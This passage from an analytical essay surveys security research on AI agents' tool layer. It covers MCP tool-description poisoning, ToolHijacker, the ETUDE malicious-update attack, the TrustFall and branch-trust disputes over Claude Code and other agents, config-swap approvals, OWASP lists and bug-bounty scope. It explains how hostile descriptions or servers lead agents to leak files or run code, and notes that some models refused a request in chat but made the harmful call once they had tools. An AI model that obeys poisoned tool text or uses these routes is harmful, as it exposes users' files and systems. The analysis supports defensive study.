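He et al. report that attacks succeeded on all six coding agents they tested once the client presented low-ranked text at a higher rank. Training the model to follow the ranking better can't correct this, because the model has no record of where the text came from.

Anthropic's browser figures suggest that safeguards outside the model can reduce successful attacks more than upgrading the model does. Without safeguards, moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 cut the attack success rate from 13.8 to 8.0 percent. Adding the improved safeguards to Sonnet 4.5 cut it to 1.9 percent. Relying on safeguards is still risky, since more than half of the attacks in the graphical-interface tests of Opus 4.6 eventually got past them.

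The client also controls what a call can do. Wallace and colleagues described their training as complementary to such controls, for example asking the user to approve certain actions.

Ranking tool definitions by author would require changes from both the model provider and the client. Only the provider can create a rank for definitions by outside authors and train a model to respect it, and it would also have to add a field for each tool's origin. The client would have to fill in that field honestly, because only the client knows which definitions it fetched from an MCP server. Once it copies them into the provider's list, they look the same as its own. OpenAI's format for gpt-oss already separates the tools it trained the model to use from all others, and tools by outside authors could go in a third category, ranked below the user.

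## Why this layer received less attention than the model

Liu, Xie and colleagues introduced the term "tool invocation prompt" in 2025 and complained that researchers had overlooked the security of these prompts. The 2024 benchmarks fit that complaint because they included no deceptive tool descriptions. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy also fits it, because the hierarchy assigns no priority level to tool definitions written by third parties. But how fair the complaint is depends on whether it is applied to research, security standards or products.

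### Research before and after September 2025

In the current version of their paper, Xie and colleagues claim only to have made the first systematic security assessment of six real coding agents. Even that claim is debatable, because *Takedown*, which examined eight coding agents, appeared in the same month. Other researchers had studied text written by tool authors well before then.

In 2023, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner published a security study of ChatGPT plugins, which let outside companies add tools to OpenAI's chatbot. ChatGPT received a description written by the plugin's developer in its prompt, much as an agent receives an MCP server's descriptions today. The researchers worked out how the platform, plugin developers and users could attack one another, then looked for signs of each attack in real plugins. The description of one plugin, for Amazon sellers, included an instruction to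 always reply in English. The instruction was probably innocent, but it changed ChatGPT's general behavior, and tool poisoning exploits the same weakness.

*Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* followed in April 2025. It presented ToolHijacker, a program that writes a name and description for a malicious tool so that an agent will choose it over legitimate ones. An agent with many tools may first retrieve a shortlist of descriptions and then have the model pick from it, so the malicious text has to succeed at both steps. Existing prompt-injection methods did this poorly, according to the paper. Invariant Labs published its tool-poisoning attack the same month, and MCPTox followed in August.

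The word "overlooked" was already out of date for tool descriptions by September 2025. It was more accurate for the call format, which Xie and colleagues attacked to stall agents, and for finished commercial products.

The claim that this layer was neglected is also fairer for defences. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (April 2025) already had a category for attacks on tool invocation, but concluded that defences "have been less studied". It cites one system that encrypts users' private data and another that checks an agent's plan by running guardrail code, but neither was aimed at hostile tool descriptions.

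Shi and colleagues report that description poisoning makes up less than 1.58 percent of the dataset behind a three-layer MCP defence by Xing and colleagues. This is weak further evidence of neglect, because a small share of a large dataset can still be many examples, and some attacks have more variants than others. At most, it shows the priorities of one project.

Claims of neglect continued after 2025. *Silent Egress* (February 2026) found that earlier work on agents had generally focused on topics other than the security of tool invocation. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (June 2026) found that agents still lacked effective supervision of tool calls. That summer, Shi and colleagues described tool-description poisoning as "comparatively underexplored", although several benchmarks for it already existed. These claims are judgements rather than counts of papers, and researchers have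 an incentive to describe their own subject as neglected. The claim that defences lag behind attacks is more believable because researchers made it both before and after the surge of interest in MCP.

### Standards and products

OWASP is a non-profit organisation whose lists of common software weaknesses many companies use as checklists. Its first list for language model applications, from August 2023, included insecure plugin design, so it covered the tool layer from the start. But that entry mainly concerned plugins that accept unchecked input from the model, whereas in tool poisoning the tool's text influences the model.

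The next edition of OWASP's list dropped the plugin entry in November 2024, the month Anthropic introduced MCP. It kept an entry on excessive agency, which covers agents with more tools or permissions than they need. In December 2025 OWASP published a separate list for agents, with entries on tool misuse and the supply chain. Its MCP list, begun in 2025, has a separate entry for tool poisoning. The standards lagged the first public demonstrations by months, which isn't long for a standards body. The MCP specification itself still has no rule on the wording of tool descriptions.

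This layer has received the least attention in products. More than a year after Invariant Labs' warning, Shaikh and Montaruli examined 12 agent frameworks and found that none checked tool descriptions. Newer releases of Claude Code and Cursor resisted Xie and colleagues' attack, but perhaps mainly because of a feature designed to save tokens.

There are several possible explanations for this record. Most rest on plausibility, but the order of events provides some evidence for and against each.

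### Different formats, changing all the time

Agents use different call formats, and some, like Cline, have changed theirs. So a finding about one agent may not apply to another, or to the same agent a few months later. Adversa AI, a security company, tested version 2.1.129 of Claude Code for a report published in May 2026, while Anthropic's current documentation describes features that need version 2.1.324.

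The timing gives this explanation some support. All ChatGPT plugins used one format, and Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner had studied them within about six months of their launch. MCP gave agents in general a common format, and public attacks followed within five months. But plugins and MCP also introduced tool descriptions written by outsiders, a more obvious reason for researchers to investigate. Because both changes came together, the timing can't show which mattered more.

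This layer may have received less attention because no company has the job of testing every client with every model and every server, whereas a model developer tests its own model before release. Differences in format and frequent changes seem less likely to be the reason. The tool description is ordinary prose in every format, and researchers have kept testing models even though they also change constantly.

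### Secret prompts

Vendors keep the prompts of most commercial agents private, and researchers can't easily study text they can't see. This explanation is plausible, but no measurement shows that secrecy reduced the amount of research.

There is also much evidence against secrecy as the explanation. Cline's prompt is public, and anyone who connects to an MCP server can read its tool descriptions. Xie and colleagues could work from leaked and extracted copies of private prompts. Companies also keep the weights and training data of their best models secret, yet there is a large literature on how those models misbehave. At most, secrecy might explain why the safety instructions and call formats of commercial agents received little study.

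### Text that developers used to write themselves

If a developer writes every tool description, there is little reason to treat one as a possible attack. This explanation has the best evidence because Wallace and colleagues stated the assumption in print in 2024, as did Ying and colleagues in 2026 with AgentVisor. Shi and colleagues say that tool descriptions have "usually been treated as trusted context".

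However, the assumption was already false for ChatGPT plugins in 2023. It is a better explanation for why early defences ignored tool descriptions than for why later ones did. Later defences may have ignored them partly because developers often test new defences on the 2024 benchmarks, which contain no hostile descriptions.

### Safety tests built around the model

Much of the testing that AI companies publish focuses on the model. Anthropic's model safety bounty, for example, pays outsiders for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past the company's safeguards on a wide range of forbidden questions. System cards also cover agents, but they don't report results for poisoned tool definitions separately from other prompt injections.

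A test that looks only at the model's answer can miss harm done through a tool. *Silent Egress* gives the example of an agent that accurately summarizes a page and, in the same run, triggers harmful side effects through a tool with network access. Gupta and colleagues similarly found models that refused a request in chat but made the harmful call once they had tools.

This explanation fits the period up to 2024 better than the present. Companies now test agents too, and OpenAI accepts reports of hijacked agents in a bounty programme alongside its ordinary security bounty. Focusing on the model made sense when most users had only a chat window, but it became a weakness when companies connected the same models to terminals and email accounts.

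### A subject filed under prompt injection

Tool poisoning is a kind of prompt injection, so a researcher or security team may assume that work on prompt injection already covers it. Shi and colleagues' model of an agent helps to show where this goes wrong. Slightly simplified, it is:

```
call(t)     = planner(memory(t), descriptions)
return(t+1) = run(call(t))
memory(t+1) = update(memory(t), call(t), return(t+1))
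```

A filter on tool output can catch the familiar kind of prompt injection, where the hostile text is in what the tool returns. Description poisoning bypasses that filter because the attacker puts the text in *descriptions* and leaves *run* unchanged.

An attacker can also change *run* without changing the text. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) demonstrates this with an attack called ETUDE, in which an update adds malicious code to an initially harmless tool that continues to do its normal job. The attack needs no hostile instructions, so a prompt-injection detector has nothing to detect. The paper recommends re-verifying tools throughout their life and enforcing security while they run.

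Ordinary software review that covers only code will miss a poisoned tool description, though it may catch a malicious update that a text scan would miss. *LLM agents security duality* points out that an attacker can induce an agent to misuse a tool even if the tool's code is safe and its interface well designed. A company might well assign code review and text scanning to different people, with nobody checking the whole tool.

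The prompt-injection label doesn't seem to have reduced research, though. ToolHijacker's developers presented it as prompt injection, which connected it to a large existing field. The label more likely harms defence, because it can make a filter on tool returns look like a complete solution.

### Divided responsibility: the TrustFall dispute

The model provider, the client developer, the server's author and the user can all affect the security of a connected tool, and each can reasonably expect another to deal with part of the problem. Anthropic, for example, reviews servers against its listing criteria before adding them to its directory, but it "does not security-audit or manage any MCP server". It advises users to write their own servers or choose providers they trust.

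Two disputes in 2026 tested this division. Both concern how servers get added to an agent, which happens before the model reads any tool description. A software project can include a file that lists MCP servers and, for each local server, the command that starts it. Teams use such files to give everyone on a project the same tools, but a stranger's project can also contain one.

In May 2026, Adversa AI's *TrustFall* described what happens when a developer downloads a project like this and opens it in a coding agent. The agent asks whether the developer trusts the folder. If the developer accepts, the agent can start the project's servers, which another file in the project can approve in advance. A local server runs with the developer's privileges, so it can read files outside the project. Because the server starts before the model has done anything, better model training can't prevent the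 harm.

Adversa AI found the same behaviour in four command-line agents, with differences only in the dialog:

| Agent | Dialog mentions MCP | Dialog lists the servers | Default answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

Its main criticism is that the user's consent isn't informed. Before version 2.1, Claude Code's dialog warned that a project's MCP file could run code, and let the user trust the folder with MCP switched off. The newer dialog asks whether the user created the project or trusts it, and mentions that Claude Code will be able to read, edit and execute files "here". A user who takes "here" to mean "in this folder" will underestimate what a server can reach.

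Adversa AI also argues that Claude Code's protections are inconsistent. Users get a separate red warning, with refusal as the default, if a project's settings would turn off permission checks, but not if the settings approve the project's own servers. Adversa AI considers the servers more dangerous, but the difference is probably smaller than it suggests, because an agent that runs any command without asking can reach the same files as a server. Still, a server is more reliable for an attacker because it doesn't depend on a decision by the model.

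Anthropic declined the report. According to Adversa AI, Anthropic's security team replied that accepting the dialog means consenting to the project's full configuration. In October 2025, Anthropic had fixed a flaw that let servers start before the user answered. It treated that flaw as a violation of the boundary, but it considers a server that starts after the user accepts to be behaving as designed. Anthropic also replied that the two settings affect different surfaces and that the red warning is an extra layer on one of them. Adversa AI questions whether users know what they are accepting, though it doesn't contest Anthropic's right to draw the boundary there.

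Anthropic's position makes sense when a person is at the keyboard, but less sense for automated runs. Some teams have Claude Code examine proposed changes on a build server, where nobody can answer a dialog. According to Anthropic's documentation, the agent loads a project's servers without asking in such runs. Consent would have to come from whoever set up the automation, possibly months before a stranger submitted the change. Adversa AI advises against running the agent this way on unreviewed changes.

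Anthropic doesn't treat everything in a trusted project as safe, either. Claude Code withholds certain credentials from remote servers named in a project's file. Since version 2.1.207, it also ignores approvals in one kind of local settings file until the user trusts the folder. These measures limit the damage from a malicious project, but a project's approval of its own servers still takes effect once the user accepts the dialog.

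Claude Code lets an administrator block such approvals on every machine, so companies that know about the setting can close the gap themselves. Alex Polyakov, Adversa AI's chief technology officer, said in Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* that he hadn't often seen companies use this option securely, but that is one vendor's impression.

### Trust that outlasts the code

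In August 2026, Kev Breen reported a related problem in Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability*. In his scenario, the maintainer of an open-source project has trusted its folder because the code is their own. Months later, they switch to a stranger's proposed version to review it and open Claude Code. That version contains an MCP file, and the server defined in it starts before the maintainer types anything, even if nobody is signed in.

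Anthropic answered that this was "working as designed". According to the reply that Immersive Labs reproduces, trusting a folder covers content that the user later checks out into it, including other branches. Anthropic compares this to Workspace Trust in the code editor VS Code and considers malicious changes to a trusted repository "outside the threat model of the trust prompt".

This has some justification. Developers routinely run code from projects they work on, and many development tools execute a project's scripts without asking for further confirmation. GitHub's *Ineligible submissions*, a page of its bug-bounty rules, treats scripts that run when a user installs a package as expected behaviour. If an agent asked for approval again after every change, users would soon stop reading the requests.

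But a maintainer opens a stranger's change to find out whether it is safe. Breen objects that trusting a repository does not mean trusting every branch that anyone might propose for it. His remedy in effect extends pinning, which Invariant Labs proposed for tool descriptions, to every file that can start programs. If such a file has changed since the user granted trust, the client would name it and ask again. Few files can start programs, so users should not be asked too often. Breen concedes that some would still approve the change without checking it.

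According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code asks for approval in interactive sessions before it uses a project's servers. A server that first appears on a stranger's branch should therefore trigger an approval request even in a trusted folder, but Breen says he saw none. A different version, a setting or an earlier approval could explain this. Anthropic didn't dispute in its reply that the server had started.

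Billieres's *MCP Config Swap* reports that when a user approved a server, Claude Code stored only its name, so somebody could later put a different program behind that name. Anthropic closed that report too, reasoning that anyone who can edit the project's file already has significant trust within the project. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes the same weakness in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Gemini CLI, where trust persists through later changes.

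Anthropic gave a similar answer about the Model Context Protocol (MCP) itself. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* concerns applications that let outside input influence the command that starts a local server. According to OX Security, Anthropic declined to change MCP and said that the application's developer is responsible for sanitising the input. The figures in the title count downloads and possible exposure, not victims, and OX Security sells a product that detects the problem. Still, it reports running commands on six live platforms, so at least some developers hadn't sanitised the input adequately.

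These cases are good evidence that divided responsibility delays fixes, but not that it discouraged research, since researchers found and reported the problems. Divided responsibility did affect what Adversa AI did next. After seeing the same behaviour in four products, the company decided that reporting to each vendor no longer made sense, because "you can responsibly disclose a vulnerability to a vendor, but not a convention".

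### Who pays for a report

A company's bug-bounty rules show which problems it considers its responsibility. Anthropic's May 2026 policy for its security programme covers infrastructure and code but excludes the model's responses. OpenAI's safety programme accepts reports of risks that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities, and it lists agents and MCP by name.

| Programme | Covered | Excluded |
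|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, security | Flaws in infrastructure and code, including ways around Claude Code's permission prompt | Model responses, social engineering, dependency hijacking |
| Anthropic, model safety | Universal jailbreaks | – |
| GitHub, for Copilot | Prompt injection with a concrete security impact | Prompt injection that only changes the output |
| OpenAI, safety | Attacker text that reliably hijacks a user's agent | – |

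Suppose a user installs a remote MCP server, and its tool description gets the agent to send a private file to the server's author. Reporting this to the author would be pointless. Anthropic's disclosure policy doesn't cover systems that third parties operate, so the server is out of scope, and Anthropic's security policy doesn't mention MCP servers. The model's compliance with the description looks like a model response, which the security programme excludes, and it isn't a universal jailbreak. If the agent also got around a permission prompt, the report would qualify, although Anthropic warns that it is already working on a broader fix and may close such reports as duplicates. If the user had approved the call without noticing the file in its arguments, as in Invariant Labs' test of Cursor, it is unclear which programme would pay.

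GitHub would ask whether the attack caused unauthorised access or an action without the required confirmation. For Copilot's chat extension in VS Code, GitHub refers researchers to Microsoft, which owns that part of the product. The case fits OpenAI's programme best, because its rule concerns the effect on the user's agent, whichever component was at fault.
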